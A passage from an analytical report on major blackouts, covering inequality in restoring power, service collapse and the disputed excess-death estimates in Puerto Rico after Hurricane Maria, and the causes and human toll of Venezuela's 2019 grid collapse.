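Income mattered too, especially in the big cities. Households in areas that recovered within the first two months earned almost twice as much as those in areas that recovered later. Newer, wealthier developments often have underground wires and a single connection to the grid, so one repair can reconnect the whole neighbourhood, whereas poorer districts of detached houses tend to have overhead wires and several connections. Román and colleagues did not attribute the gap to deliberate favouritism. In Mayagüez and a few other places, poorer people had the advantage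 because they live nearer the centre or in blocks of flats.

The satellite mostly detected street lights, which often came back later than power for buildings. Its data probably overstate how long people waited, since the Government of Puerto Rico gives an average of 84 days. The data also counted light from private generators as grid power, which could make richer areas appear to have recovered sooner than they did.

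*Energy inequality and clientelism in the wake of disasters* (Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter, 2021) avoided these problems by using PREPA's records of where and when it sent repair crews. Across 18,614 deployments, the median was 78 days after the storm. In San Juan, the wealthy beachfront district of Condado waited less than 40 days on average, while the nearby Luis Llorens Torres public housing project waited more than 100. The last crews went out about 425 days after Maria, in November 2018, three months after PREPA reported that all eligible customers had power.

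Tormos-Aponte and colleagues examined whether politics had influenced the order in which power was restored. Opposition mayors had accused the government of favouring towns that voted for the ruling party, and that party appointed PREPA's executives. The median wait was 74 days in municipalities that had voted for the governor in 2016 and 83 days in those that had voted for the opposition. When the researchers used a statistical model to account for wind and flood damage, urban density, nearby hospitals and other priorities, the gap shrank to about three days.

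Social disadvantage made a bigger difference. The model predicted that areas ranked most vulnerable on an index of poverty, race, disability and housing would wait about 17 days longer for power than those ranked least vulnerable. Urban density made an even larger difference, about 30 days between the least and most urban areas.

The evidence for political favouritism is fairly weak. Three days is a small effect, and election results vary only across the 78 municipalities, so the sample is much less informative than 18,614 deployments might suggest. A crew's arrival is also an imperfect measure of when power returned. The evidence on density is much stronger because both studies reached the same finding with entirely different data. A utility that follows the standard rule will tend to leave rural people until last, and often poor people as well, whether or not anyone intends it.

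### The rebuild and the later blackouts

Estimates for a permanent rebuild ranged from $2 billion to $30 billion, depending largely on how ambitious the new grid would be. One $17.6 billion plan would have taken ten years and moved transmission lines off the mountaintops.

By July 2019, almost two years after Maria, neither FEMA nor the federal housing department had funded any long-term grid projects. GAO found that this was partly because FEMA had not explained in writing what it would pay for. Congress had allowed FEMA to fund a stronger grid than the old one, but the agency had not said which standards it would accept or what it meant by "resilience". In September 2020, FEMA awarded PREPA about $9.5 billion for the rebuild.

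The government also broke up PREPA's monopoly. In 2021 LUMA Energy, a US-Canadian consortium, took over the transmission and distribution system under a 15-year contract, as described in The Conversation's *Puerto Rico's vulnerability to hurricanes is magnified by weak government*. In September 2022 Hurricane Fiona, a much weaker storm than Maria, blacked out the whole island again. Another private company, Genera, began running PREPA's power plants in 2023.

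The next two big blackouts happened without a hurricane. Early on 31 December 2024, nearly 1.3 million customers, about 90 percent of the total, lost power after an underground cable failed. Most had it back within about a day and a half. On 16 April 2025 all 1.4 million customers lost power, and hundreds of thousands also lost running water. LUMA's preliminary explanation was that vegetation had grown too close to a transmission line and protective equipment had failed to contain the fault. It took about two days to reconnect nearly everyone.

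A month later the US Department of Energy issued emergency orders for PREPA to keep more of its oil-fired plants running and to clear vegetation from around its high-voltage lines. By then, many residents no longer relied on the grid alone, and well over 100,000 homes had rooftop solar panels, usually with batteries. Small power sources like these, located near the people who use them, are called distributed generation. At the start of 2026, PREPA was still in the bankruptcy it had begun before Maria, and the government was in court trying to end LUMA's contract.

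## Puerto Rico: services, survival and the count of the dead

While crews repaired the grid, Puerto Ricans had to get water, food and medical care without electricity, many of them for months. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), a Harvard-led survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households, is the best record of how long the outages lasted. In the 102 days from the storm to 31 December 2017, the average household spent 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage.

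These averages are minimums. People answered in bands, such as 8 to 14 days, and the researchers used the bottom of each band. They also stopped counting on 31 December, when about four in ten customers still had no power. The Government of Puerto Rico's average of 84 days probably comes from this survey. If so, the cut-off date partly explains why that average is shorter than the waits in the satellite study.

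Most households either got services back fairly quickly or waited for months. Long waits were especially common in remote areas, and in the most remote places 83 percent of households had no electricity for the whole 102 days.

### Water, phones, fuel and food

Water systems failed along with the power. A month after the storm, 20 of the island's 51 wastewater treatment plants were still out of service (Lugo and Rivera, 2023, *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*). Leptospirosis, a bacterial disease that spreads through water contaminated by animal urine, broke out in the following weeks. An epidemiology specialist interviewed for *The impact of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico’s health system* (Rodríguez-Madera, Varas-Díaz and colleagues, 2021) said the health department could not establish whether the outbreak was an epidemic because regional offices had stopped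 sending the reports it relied on.

The day after Maria, about 95 percent of mobile phone sites were out of service. Coverage came back roughly twice as fast as electricity, probably because companies could bring generators to their masts without waiting for the grid. Meanwhile, people drove to hilltops and motorway verges to find a signal. Almost 9 percent of households in the most remote areas told Kishore and colleagues that they had been unable to reach 911.

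Filling stations ran short of petrol and diesel within days, though there was fuel on the island, because distributors lacked drivers, clear roads and working phones to arrange deliveries. Food, about 85 percent of which Puerto Rico imports, was also hard to distribute. Ships began to arrive again within a few days, but thousands of containers sat at the port of San Juan because nobody could move them. The German scenario had predicted much the same.

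Even where shops had food, people needed cash to buy it. Most card terminals and cash machines were not working, and customers queued for hours at the few banks that opened. More than a million residents received food benefits on an electronic card, which they could use only where the terminals worked.

### How a power cut becomes a missed treatment

A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to Rivera-Hernandez, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The rest depended on generators or offered only part of their usual care.

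Smaller clinics and pharmacies often had no generator at all. In the Harvard-led survey, 31 percent of households reported some disruption to medical care. The most common problem was getting medicines, which affected 14 percent. Nearly 10 percent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity, 9 percent found a clinic or hospital closed, and 6 percent found no doctor. A household in San Juan was about as likely to report a problem as one in the mountains, perhaps because living near a pharmacy didn't help if it had no power.

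Dialysis patients were the most obvious group at risk of dying. They usually need a machine to clean their blood three times a week because their kidneys have failed, and many would die within a couple of weeks without it. Each session takes several hours and uses more than a hundred litres of purified water. So when the grid failed, a clinic needed a generator that could run for weeks, a steady supply of diesel, and clean water at a time when the waterworks had no power either. Its nurses and patients needed petrol to get there, and the clinic had no easy way to tell them if its hours changed.

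When one of these ran short, the clinic treated fewer people. The epidemiology specialist gave the example of a clinic that has to cut dialysis from its usual eight hours a day to four because its generator is failing. On the small island of Vieques, the storm put the only hospital and its dialysis unit out of action, and patients had to fly to the main island for treatment.

Yet Rivera-Hernandez and colleagues found no rise in deaths among dialysis patients. They used federal records of everyone who received dialysis at a Puerto Rican facility between 2012 and early 2020, and compared the trends before and after October 2017. About 8 percent of patients died within six months, both before and after the storm. But the number of patients on the island fell by 261, or 9 percent, and the share who had treatment elsewhere in the following quarter rose from 7 percent to about 13 percent. Florida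 was the most common destination.

The researchers think planning explains the result. Dialysis providers had learned from Hurricane Katrina and from Hurricane Sandy, after which deaths among kidney patients did rise. In Puerto Rico, some clinics brought in generators, water filters and medical supplies from the mainland, and federal health officials declared kidney patients a top priority.

Death certificates are less reassuring. Lugo and Rivera estimated that kidney failure caused 129 more deaths than expected between the storm and the end of March 2018, with a range of 31 to 257. They suggest that dialysis centres lost power and that their generators could not run for so long.

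Both results could be right. The dialysis study looked for a change that lasted until March 2020, so a sharp rise in October 2017 that was over by spring might barely show. It also tracked only about 2,800 patients at a time. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) mentions two dialysis providers with 2,000 to 4,000 patients each, so the federal data may have missed some people. Many people who die of kidney failure were also never on dialysis. The study is good evidence against a large, lasting rise in deaths among the patients it followed, a remarkable result after months without a grid, but it cannot rule out a few dozen extra deaths in the first weeks.

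### Generators, kitchens and neighbours

People who could afford a generator usually ran it for a few hours a day to cool the refrigerator and charge phones. They had to queue for petrol, put up with the noise and risk carbon monoxide poisoning. Others queued for ice to keep food and insulin cold. In the mountains, people washed clothes in rivers and piped water down from springs, some of it unsafe to drink.

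A lot of the early help came from neighbours. They cleared roads with their own saws and machetes, checked on old people who lived alone, and cooked together before the food in their freezers spoiled. Community groups opened mutual-support centres with shared kitchens, some of them in abandoned schools. World Central Kitchen, a charity that the chef José Andrés founded, worked with local cooks and served more than three million meals. There was some looting, and thieves took generators and diesel, but public order did not collapse.

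Health workers improvised as well. In 2019, Rodríguez-Madera and colleagues interviewed ten health professionals and ten administrators, and heard of doctors who saw patients in local pharmacies and acupuncturists who travelled between communities. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees blamed the collapse of care mainly on poor disaster management, and many also thought the health system had been collapsing before the storm. With only 20 interviewees, chosen for their experience, the study cannot show how common any of this was, but it gives a good sense of how little guidance staff had.

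In the mountain town of Adjuntas, a community organisation called Casa Pueblo had put solar panels on its building years earlier, and they still worked after the hurricane. Residents came to charge phones and use medical equipment, and Casa Pueblo handed out thousands of solar lamps.

### Leaving the island

By the end of February 2018, 241,251 people had left the island, about 8 percent of the population, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying* (2018). Some soon came back. The US Census Bureau estimated that the population fell by about 130,000, or 4 percent, between July 2017 and July 2018. The island had already been losing people every year before the storm.

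Kishore and colleagues found less movement. Only 2.8 percent of the people in their sample had left home because of the hurricane, and just over half of those had moved elsewhere in Puerto Rico. But the interviewers could not question households that had left together, so the survey must have missed many emigrants. It is more useful for showing who left. The median age of those who had gone and not returned was 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. The survey also found that 5.5 percent of the sample had moved into their current home because of the storm.

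Leaving the island probably protected many sick people, since they could reach a hospital with power. It also made deaths in Puerto Rico much harder to count.

### From 64 deaths to 2,975

In December 2017 the official death toll was 64. It included only deaths confirmed by the island's forensic institute, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to the town. In practice the count covered people the storm killed directly, through drowning, flying debris or collapsing buildings.

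The official count missed almost everyone who died because they could not get treatment. Doctors could have listed the hurricane as a contributing cause on the death certificate, but few did. Most had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* reports that some doctors said they worried about legal liability. The registry's offices had lost power and had to work on paper. The health department later required all doctors to take training in certifying hurricane deaths, according to *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico*.

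Researchers can avoid relying on doctors' judgements by estimating excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected for that population and season. The hard part is deciding how many deaths to expect.

The government had stopped releasing its mortality figures in December 2017, so Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households door to door. Of the 9,522 people in those households, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of the year. That is an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Applying the difference between the two rates to the whole island gives an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths.

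News media around the world reported the number, usually without its 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because each death in the sample represents more than 300 on the island. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because no one was left in the household to report their deaths. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimate rose to 5,740.

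A letter by Kane, which *Detailed Discussion* reproduces along with the researchers' reply, pointed out a problem with the sample. The same households had reported only 18 deaths in the nearly nine months before the storm, a rate of 2.6 per 1,000 when the official rate was 8.3. The researchers replied that they had not used the figures from before the storm, and that an adjustment for people living alone brought them close to normal. But the same adjustment raises the rate after the storm to 18.2 per 1,000, which would mean 8,000 or 9,000 excess deaths by the end of the year. (*Detailed Discussion* says 30,000, apparently by treating 102 days as a full year.)

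The death registry makes the survey's estimate of 4,645 very hard to accept. The survey's rate implies at least 12,000 deaths in the 102 days after Maria, but the registry recorded only 11,375 in the 122 days from September through December. Registering a death took 17 days on average after the storm, up from 12, but nobody has found evidence of thousands of unregistered deaths. The survey is much better evidence about lost services than about the number of dead.

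Three days after the survey appeared, the government released its death records. According to those records, 1,427 more people died from September to December 2017 than on average in the same months of 2013 to 2016.

The demographers Santos-Lozada and Howard used the records to calculate a lower estimate in *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* (2018). KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain* gives their figures as 459 excess deaths in September, 564 in October and 116 in November, a total of 1,139, with deaths back to normal in December. They counted only deaths above the upper limit of the usual range, so the estimate is deliberately cautious. They also did not adjust for people leaving the island.

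The government had meanwhile commissioned a study from George Washington University. The study used records from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, given the population's age, sex and local level of development. The prediction for September 2017 to February 2018 was 13,633 deaths, but the registry recorded 16,608. The difference is 2,975, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290. In August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

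### Why the estimates differ

Studies based on death records roughly agree on the number of excess deaths in the first two months, September and October. George Washington University estimated 1,271, and Santos-Lozada and Howard estimated 1,023. The University of Maryland reported an estimate of 1,205 by Cruz-Cano and Mead. In *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, Spagat and van Weezel (2020) estimated 910, using deaths from 2010 to 2016 to predict deaths in each month of 2017. They found much weaker evidence of excess deaths in November and December.

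The estimates diverge after October, mainly because of migration. If people leave, fewer deaths should occur on the island in a normal winter. A researcher who ignores this expects too many deaths and so underestimates the excess.

George Washington University's team estimated 1,191 excess deaths when it assumed the population followed the census estimates, and 2,975 when it subtracted the people who left (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, the journal version of the study). Both estimates use the same death records and cover the same six months, but their confidence intervals don't overlap because neither includes the uncertainty about migration.

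| Study | Period | Allows for people leaving after the storm? | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kishore and colleagues | 20 September to 31 December | Not in the usual way: a household survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
| *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* | September to November | No | 1,139 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | September and October | No | 910 (440 to 1,390) |
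| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, census version | September to February | No | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, preferred version | September to February | Yes | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |
| Cowan and colleagues | 13 September to 31 March | No: simple comparison with the year before | 1,650 |

The official figure rightly allows for migration, but the allowance looks too large. In the census version of the model, expected deaths were about 15,400. Subtracting the emigrants lowers this to 13,633, a cut of nearly 12 percent, although only about 8 percent of the population had left even by the end of the period. This would require those who left to have been more likely to die than those who stayed, but the survey suggests they were much younger. If the emigrants had faced an average risk and had all left on the first day, excess deaths would be about 2,400.

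Figures from Cowan and colleagues give a similar rough estimate. They counted 18,510 deaths in the six and a half months around and after Maria, compared with 16,860 a year earlier. Applying the earlier death rate to the smaller population gives about 2,200 excess deaths.

Daily death records combined with mobile phone data on migration suggest a higher figure, about 3,400 excess deaths by mid-April 2018, and Cowan and colleagues cite a review that favoured 3,000 to 3,500. Deaths also vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to hurricanes, such as influenza. Over about 100 days, this variation has a standard deviation of around 600 deaths. A total of between 2,000 and 3,500 by the following spring seems most likely. The estimate of 2,975 is reasonable, but its uncertainty is much wider than the published interval.

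The death toll could grow if researchers counted for longer. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* (2024) found that death rates in US states stayed above normal for about 14 years after a cyclone. That is an average over many storms, most far weaker than Maria, and it is hard to separate a storm's effects from other causes over such a long time. Still, the finding suggests that counts ending after six months miss some deaths.

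### How many of these deaths the outage caused

No study has separated the deaths the outage caused from those the storm would have caused with the grid intact. The storm also blocked roads, damaged hospitals and destroyed homes. But several kinds of evidence suggest that far more people died from the loss of services than from wind and water, and the outage was a major reason those services were lost.

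Puerto Rico's death rate rose by about 74 percent on the day after Hurricane Maria's landfall and stayed above normal until roughly mid-April 2018, by which time PREPA had reconnected about 96 percent of its customers. In Louisiana, by contrast, about 40 percent of the excess deaths from Hurricane Katrina occurred on the day the levees broke. After Hurricane Georges damaged Puerto Rico's grid in 1998, the death rate had also stayed high for more than three months, with about 1,400 excess deaths.

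Another is what people died of. By the end of March 2018, Lugo and Rivera estimated 587 excess deaths from heart disease, 252 from diabetes, 195 from pneumonia and influenza and 153 from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Deaths from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases rose too. They found no clear rise in deaths from traffic accidents, falls or cancer. Most of the illnesses behind the increase become dangerous when people can't get medicines, clean water or regular care. However, the estimates have wide ranges, and 402 of the excess deaths had no defined cause. Some of the pneumonia and influenza deaths were probably normal for winter.

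Relatives in the household survey gave similar accounts. They attributed about a third of the 38 deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care, and nearly one in ten directly to the hurricane. At the 2016 death rate, the sample would have had about 23 deaths in that period, so about 15 were excess. The 12 or 13 deaths attributed to interrupted care are too few to show that it explains most of the excess, and nobody checked the relatives' judgement against medical records. Interrupted care also covers more than lost power, since a patient may have missed treatment because of a landslide.

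If the outage were the main cause, death rates might be highest where it lasted longest. Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between remoteness and the death rate, even though remote households waited much longer for power, but they recorded so few deaths that they could easily have missed a link. The larger data set does show a link with poverty. In the least developed municipalities, deaths over the six months were 43 percent above the expected number, and they were still about 50 percent above it at the end of February. Men aged 65 and over were also at higher risk throughout. Poorer areas tended to wait longer for repair crews, but their residents were also already in worse health and living in weaker houses.

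Cowan and colleagues mapped deaths from chronic disease by neighbourhood in the months after Maria and in the same months a year earlier, then compared the areas where deaths clustered with the rest of the island. The clusters were more common in neighbourhoods with many people over 65, many blocks of flats and many households without a car. A power cut could plausibly be worse for all three groups. Lifts stop, pumps no longer bring water to the upper floors, and people without a car cannot easily look for an open pharmacy.

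The study did not measure how long each neighbourhood was without power, though, so it cannot test that explanation. It also grouped together places where deaths rose and places where they had been high all along. Of the 147 neighbourhoods with clusters after the storm, 102 also had them the year before. Blocks of flats in Puerto Rico often house older people, which could explain part of that link. Neighbourhood data also cannot show whether the people who died were the ones who lived in flats or had no car.

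The official count of 64 is a rough estimate of how many people the storm killed directly. Even if the true number was several times higher, most of the 2,000 to 3,500 excess deaths were indirect, and the outage probably contributed to more than half of those. Any exact percentage would be a guess. A blackout in good weather, with open roads and undamaged hospitals, would presumably kill fewer people per week.

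### Lost output and outside help

The National Hurricane Center estimated the storm's damage at $90 billion for Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands together. Most of that is damage to buildings, roads and equipment, so the figure is a poor measure of what the outage cost. Lugo and Rivera cite a loss of $780 million in agriculture, about 80 percent of the value of the island's crops, but wind caused most of that loss.

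Lost output is a better measure of the outage, and it was surprisingly modest. Puerto Rico's real gross national product fell by roughly 4 to 5 percent in the year to June 2018, or about $3 billion. The economy had been shrinking for most of the previous decade, so part of this would have happened anyway. But spending on repairs and relief counts as output, which hides some of the loss. A fall that small after months of blackout suggests that large employers found other power sources well before most households did. Many of the island's drug and medical device factories, which earn much of its export income, had their own generators. Even so, interruptions at Baxter's plants left hospitals across the United States short of small bags of saline.

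These figures also leave out most of what households lost. Someone who spends each morning queueing for ice and fuel, then washes clothes by hand, loses a great deal, but that loss barely affects national output.

Outside help kept the losses down. Puerto Rico was a small area without power in a much larger country that had plenty, and its people, as US citizens, could fly to Florida without a visa. The mainland sent food, fuel, generators and line crews, and treated patients the island could not. The dialysis study is probably the best evidence that this help saved lives, because its patients would have died quickly without treatment. Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many lives aid saved overall.

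Much of the aid was slow or badly organised. FEMA hired a company with one employee to supply 30 million emergency meals, and cancelled the contract after the company had delivered 50,000. The navy sent a hospital ship, the *Comfort*, with room for 250 patients. It admitted 290 in 53 days, while hospitals on shore were struggling to keep their generators running. Patients generally needed a referral to get aboard, and hospitals without reliable phones had trouble arranging one.

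### Solar power after the storm

Before Maria, only a few thousand Puerto Rican homes had solar panels, and most of those systems shut down when the grid did, to protect line crews. Afterwards, people began to buy batteries too. A home with both can disconnect from the grid and keep a refrigerator, some lights and medical equipment running for days, as long as the sun shines and the household limits its power use at night.

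By the start of 2026, around one customer in ten had rooftop solar. Repeated blackouts gave families good reason to install it, and they mostly paid for it themselves, through loans or leases. When power plants break down and supply runs short, LUMA now draws on tens of thousands of home batteries, whose owners it pays, to avoid or reduce load shedding. In Adjuntas, Casa Pueblo helped build a small solar grid that can keep more than a dozen businesses in the town centre running during a blackout.

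Solar has mostly reached people who own a house with a sound roof and can get credit. Tenants, people in blocks of flats and many poorer pensioners are still without it. Many of them live in the neighbourhoods where Cowan and colleagues found clusters of deaths. Congress had set aside $1 billion for solar and batteries aimed at vulnerable households, but in May 2025 the US Department of Energy moved $365 million of it to repairs on the main grid.

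## Venezuela, 2019: a collapsed grid and a slow restart

On the afternoon of 7 March 2019, nearly all of Venezuela lost power. Operators mainly had to restart the grid rather than rebuild it, because no storm had hit and most poles and wires were undamaged. Even so, most cities went without electricity for more than 90 hours, according to CSIS's *Venezuela's Man-Made Power Outage*, and the grid collapsed several more times that month.

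### One dam and three lines

The Guri dam, in the south-east, can generate about 10,000 megawatts and supplied roughly 80 percent of the country's electricity. Most Venezuelans live hundreds of kilometres away, in the north and west. Three 765-kilovolt lines carry the power to them, running side by side from Guri to a substation at Malena, near the Orinoco river, and on to another at San Gerónimo, where the route branches towards Caracas and the west.

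An older 400-kilovolt system takes a different route through the east, but Molina Guzmán (2019) estimated in *Análisis de falla del Sistema Eléctrico Nacional* that it could carry only 15 to 20 percent of the hydropower to the centre and west. Molina Guzmán directed the electrical engineering school at the Central University of Venezuela and wrote the analysis five days after the collapse, while parts of the country were still without power.

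Oil- and gas-fired plants should have backed up Venezuela's hydropower. In 2009, when drought was causing regular blackouts, the government budgeted $5 billion for 6,000 megawatts of new thermal capacity. It later cut the target to 1,450 megawatts but not the budget, according to *Nationwide Blackout in Venezuela*, an account by the independent news site Caracas Chronicles based on industry sources. By March 2019, Zulia, the western state whose capital is Maracaibo, had only 395 of its 2,918 megawatts working, and the central region had 2,400 of 10,360. Breakdowns and fuel shortages had pushed hydropower's share of the country's supply from 64 percent in 2013 to about 85 percent.

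### 7 March, step by step

Many neighbourhoods in Zulia had already lost power at 1 p.m. Shortly before 5 p.m., a fault hit the main corridor around Malena. People in the industry told Caracas Chronicles that one line overheated and went out of service, and its load then overloaded the other two. Molina Guzmán thought a fire had heated all three lines, causing the protective equipment at Malena to disconnect them. In both accounts, Guri lost most of its customers almost at once.

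Engineers call this sudden loss of load "load rejection". It left Guri with far too much generation for its customers, the opposite of the shortage in Texas in 2021. Water was still pushing the turbines but there was little load to hold them back, so they sped up and the frequency rose. A dam cannot stop the water instantly, because closing the gates too fast could burst the pipes that feed the turbines.

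Guri's control system disconnected generators in stages to lower the frequency. But the dams had lost 7,000 to 8,000 megawatts of load, by Molina Guzmán's estimate, and the frequency kept rising until the staff disconnected the remaining generators. Two smaller dams downstream, Macagua and Caruachi, then also shut down.

In the centre and west, the few thermal plants still running could meet only a small part of demand. Automatic load shedding could hardly have closed the gap. The thermal plants also relied on Guri to keep the frequency steady, and without it they disconnected too. A few areas kept their power because Corpoelec, the state utility, isolated them or because they did not depend on the main lines. Chatham House noted that the blackout also reached the Brazilian state of Roraima.

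### Why the restart took so long

Molina Guzmán estimated that a utility with working equipment, communications and qualified staff could have restored power to the whole country in 4 to 6 hours. This is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the average length of ordinary interruptions. Spain needed about 15 hours to restore power after its 2025 blackout, even with help from its neighbours.

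In April 2008, a suspected forest fire disabled the same 765-kilovolt system, affecting 13 states and the capital for nearly five hours, according to Industrial Info Resources (2008). Some generators kept running that time, so operators did not have to restart the grid from nothing.

In 2019 Corpoelec tried several times to restart the grid from Guri, but it kept collapsing. The worst setback came around midday on Saturday 9 March, when much of the country lost the power it had just regained. CSIS reports that 96 percent of Venezuela's telecommunications infrastructure was offline that day.

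Each failed attempt to restart the grid could also damage equipment, because demand surges when power returns and can overload it. IHS Markit concluded that repeated attempts by unskilled workers had damaged generators, transformers and lines, leaving the grid weaker than before. Transformers and substations in Maracaibo caught fire after the power came back, according to Bloomberg's *Venezuela’s Oil Capital Was Ransacked When the Lights Went Out*.

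Corpoelec had lost many of the people who knew how to do this work. A board member of the electricity workers' union told Argus that almost 30,000 skilled technicians had left since 2017 and that unskilled political appointees had replaced them (*Blackouts cut Venezuela Mar oil output*, 2019). The number comes from a critic of the government, but other accounts also describe a large loss of expertise. The minister who ran Corpoelec was a former National Guard general with no apparent engineering background.

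Molina Guzmán suggested that serious equipment damage might also explain the delay. Repairs would take 15 to 60 days if the fault had wrecked the Malena substation, and one to three years if the turbines at Guri had broken when they sped up. The order in which the regions recovered is more consistent with trouble on the main lines, since power returned first to Bolívar, where the dams are, and to the rest of the east, which the 400-kilovolt system could reach.

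Parts of Caracas had power again within about a day, then lost it on 9 March. Many areas across the country recovered on 12 March. According to *Chaos in Maracaibo*, a report by Zulia's human rights commission, Codhez, power began to return to the state at about 9 p.m. on 11 March, after more than 100 hours, but some districts of Maracaibo waited 125 hours, until the following evening. Large parts of the city were still dark on 14 March. Sources disagree about whether the blackout lasted five days or a week because power returned at different times in different places.

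The repaired grid soon failed again. On 25 March a fire at Guri's main substation blacked out 20 states and Caracas. Soon afterwards, as technicians worked through the night to restore power, a large transformer exploded at a substation there, Argus reported. By 31 March the country had suffered up to five national blackouts in 24 days. Another hit much of the country overnight on 9 April. On 22 July Caracas and more than half the states lost power again, although most of the capital had it back by the next day.

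### The disputed cause

MPR News reported in *Venezuela plunges into darkness amidst widespread outage* (2019) that Corpoelec blamed the blackout on an "attack" on Guri the same evening. President Nicolás Maduro accused the United States of a cyberattack on the dam's control system, and later of "electromagnetic attacks". After the fire on 25 March, he said terrorists had started it deliberately and "criminal hands" had then knocked out transformers during the repairs (Taipei Times, 2019).

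Maduro's government never produced evidence of an attack that outside engineers could check. The United States did want Maduro gone. It had recognised the opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as president in January and imposed sanctions on Venezuelan oil.

Venezuelan energy experts rejected the cyberattack claim because Guri's operating systems had no internet connection and physical entry would be almost impossible (Viscidi and Graham, 2021). But malware reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran around 2010, so being offline does not rule out an attack. A better objection is that a fault on the power lines can explain everything that happened at Guri without any attack on its controls.

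The best evidence for a fire comes from a weather satellite that detects heat. José Aguilar, an expert on Venezuela's grid, and a specialist at Texas Tech University compared the satellite's readings with the routes of the power lines. Associated Press (2019) reported that they found three fires close to the 765-kilovolt lines on the day of the blackout, and others near lower-voltage lines a day earlier. The data cannot show that a fire tripped a line, and since bush fires are common there in the dry season, some might have been nearby by chance. Aguilar called the findings "very incriminating" but accepted that something else could have happened, according to Associated Press' *Engineer* (2019).

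Poor maintenance makes the fire explanation more likely. Two engineers cited by Viscidi and Graham said crews had stopped clearing brush under the power lines three years earlier. In February 2018 the authorities had detained a union leader, Elio Palacios, for saying that a national blackout was imminent.

A bush fire under badly maintained power lines most likely caused the blackout, but without an independent investigation nobody can rule out sabotage, including arson. Whatever the trigger, Venezuela could probably have restored most of its supply within a day or two if it had had more working thermal plants and enough experienced staff. The plants had been breaking down for years before the oil sanctions of January 2019, so those sanctions can't explain their condition, although sanctions later made it harder to import spare parts.

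### Water, phones and hospitals

Caracas is about 900 metres above sea level, and pumps lift most of its water from reservoirs below the city. When the pumps stopped, people queued at springs on the mountain to the north or collected water from streams and storm drains. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR, 2019), residents of the San Agustín district drew water from the Guaire, the river that carries the capital's sewage.

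Phone and internet service recovered slowly. About 119 hours after the blackout began, connectivity was only 63 percent of normal. WBUR (2019) reported that people's phone batteries were dead in Táchira, on the Colombian border. These communication problems made it hard for doctors and patients' groups to find out who had died.

By the afternoon of 11 March, half of the country's hospitals were running on generators and 73 percent had no running water. "In Venezuela" (2019) describes a survey of 40 hospitals by the Venezuelan organisation Doctors for Health, which found that even before the blackout, the average hospital lost power for almost three hours a day and only 55 percent of hospitals had working backup power.

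Backup generators often powered only part of a hospital. At a children's hospital in Maracaibo, a generator powered an operating theatre and one floor but could not run the air conditioning in the chemotherapy ward, so twelve children missed their treatment. At another hospital in the city, 50 dialysis machines stood idle. Two private dialysis centres had no generator, and one also had no drinking water.

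Death counts do not capture all the harm from the blackouts. *Venezuela* (Salas, 2019) describes Yamilex Álvarez, who was in an induced coma in Maracaibo after brain surgery. On 25 March, doctors were about to remove her breathing tube when the second big blackout began. They could not use the scanner to check the result of the operation, so they left the tube in. Her lungs bled, and she needed a tracheostomy, a breathing hole cut in the throat.

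### How many people died

The government published no figures on deaths from the blackout, so the counts come from doctors, patients' groups and human rights organisations.

Codevida, a coalition that campaigns for the right to health, reported on 9 March that 15 people had died for lack of dialysis. Nine died in Zulia, two in Trujillo and four at a hospital in Caracas, according to Panamá América's *Aseguran que el apagón ya cobró la vida de más de 80* (2019). But the health minister, Carlos Alvarado, said that 15 to 17 patients had moved to other units without serious consequences, RTP Madeira reported. Codhez's more detailed account of deaths at named clinics makes his claim hard to believe, at least for Maracaibo.

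| Count | What it covers | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Dialysis patients, reported by 9 March | Codevida, in Panamá América | Covers only the first days, and the minister denied it |
| 20 | Dialysis patients across the country | Civil society groups, in IACHR | Unverified, and may overlap with hospital deaths |
| 25 | Deaths mostly in medical facilities, 14 of them on 9 March | Civil society groups, in IACHR | Misses people who died at home or in hospitals that did not report |
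| At least 12 | Seven hospital and five dialysis patients in Maracaibo | Codhez | Covers one city, and probably overlaps with the other counts |
| More than 80 | The whole country | Panamá América's headline | Far above the other counts |

Some of these patients might have died even in a normal week. Caracas Chronicles' *Health in 2019* (2019) reports that the national hospital survey had linked 79 deaths to power failures between 19 November 2018 and 9 February 2019, or about one a day. Twenty-five deaths in roughly six days would be about four times that rate, if the two counts covered similar hospitals.

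The documented toll is a few dozen deaths, but the real one was probably higher. Between 550 and 600 Venezuelans die on an ordinary day. A 10 percent rise over six days would mean about 350 extra deaths, and a survey of 40 hospitals could easily miss most of them. Researchers have not estimated excess deaths as they did for Puerto Rico, because the government had largely stopped publishing health statistics.

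The length of the blackout probably mattered a great deal for dialysis patients. About 10,000 Venezuelans depended on the treatment, and many units had closed. If the power had stayed off for a month, thousands might have died in this group alone.

### Dollars for ice and water

Hyperinflation had made banknotes so scarce and worthless that Venezuelans paid for almost everything by card or bank transfer. The blackout disrupted both, so shops whose card readers still worked had huge queues, and others wanted cash, preferably US dollars.

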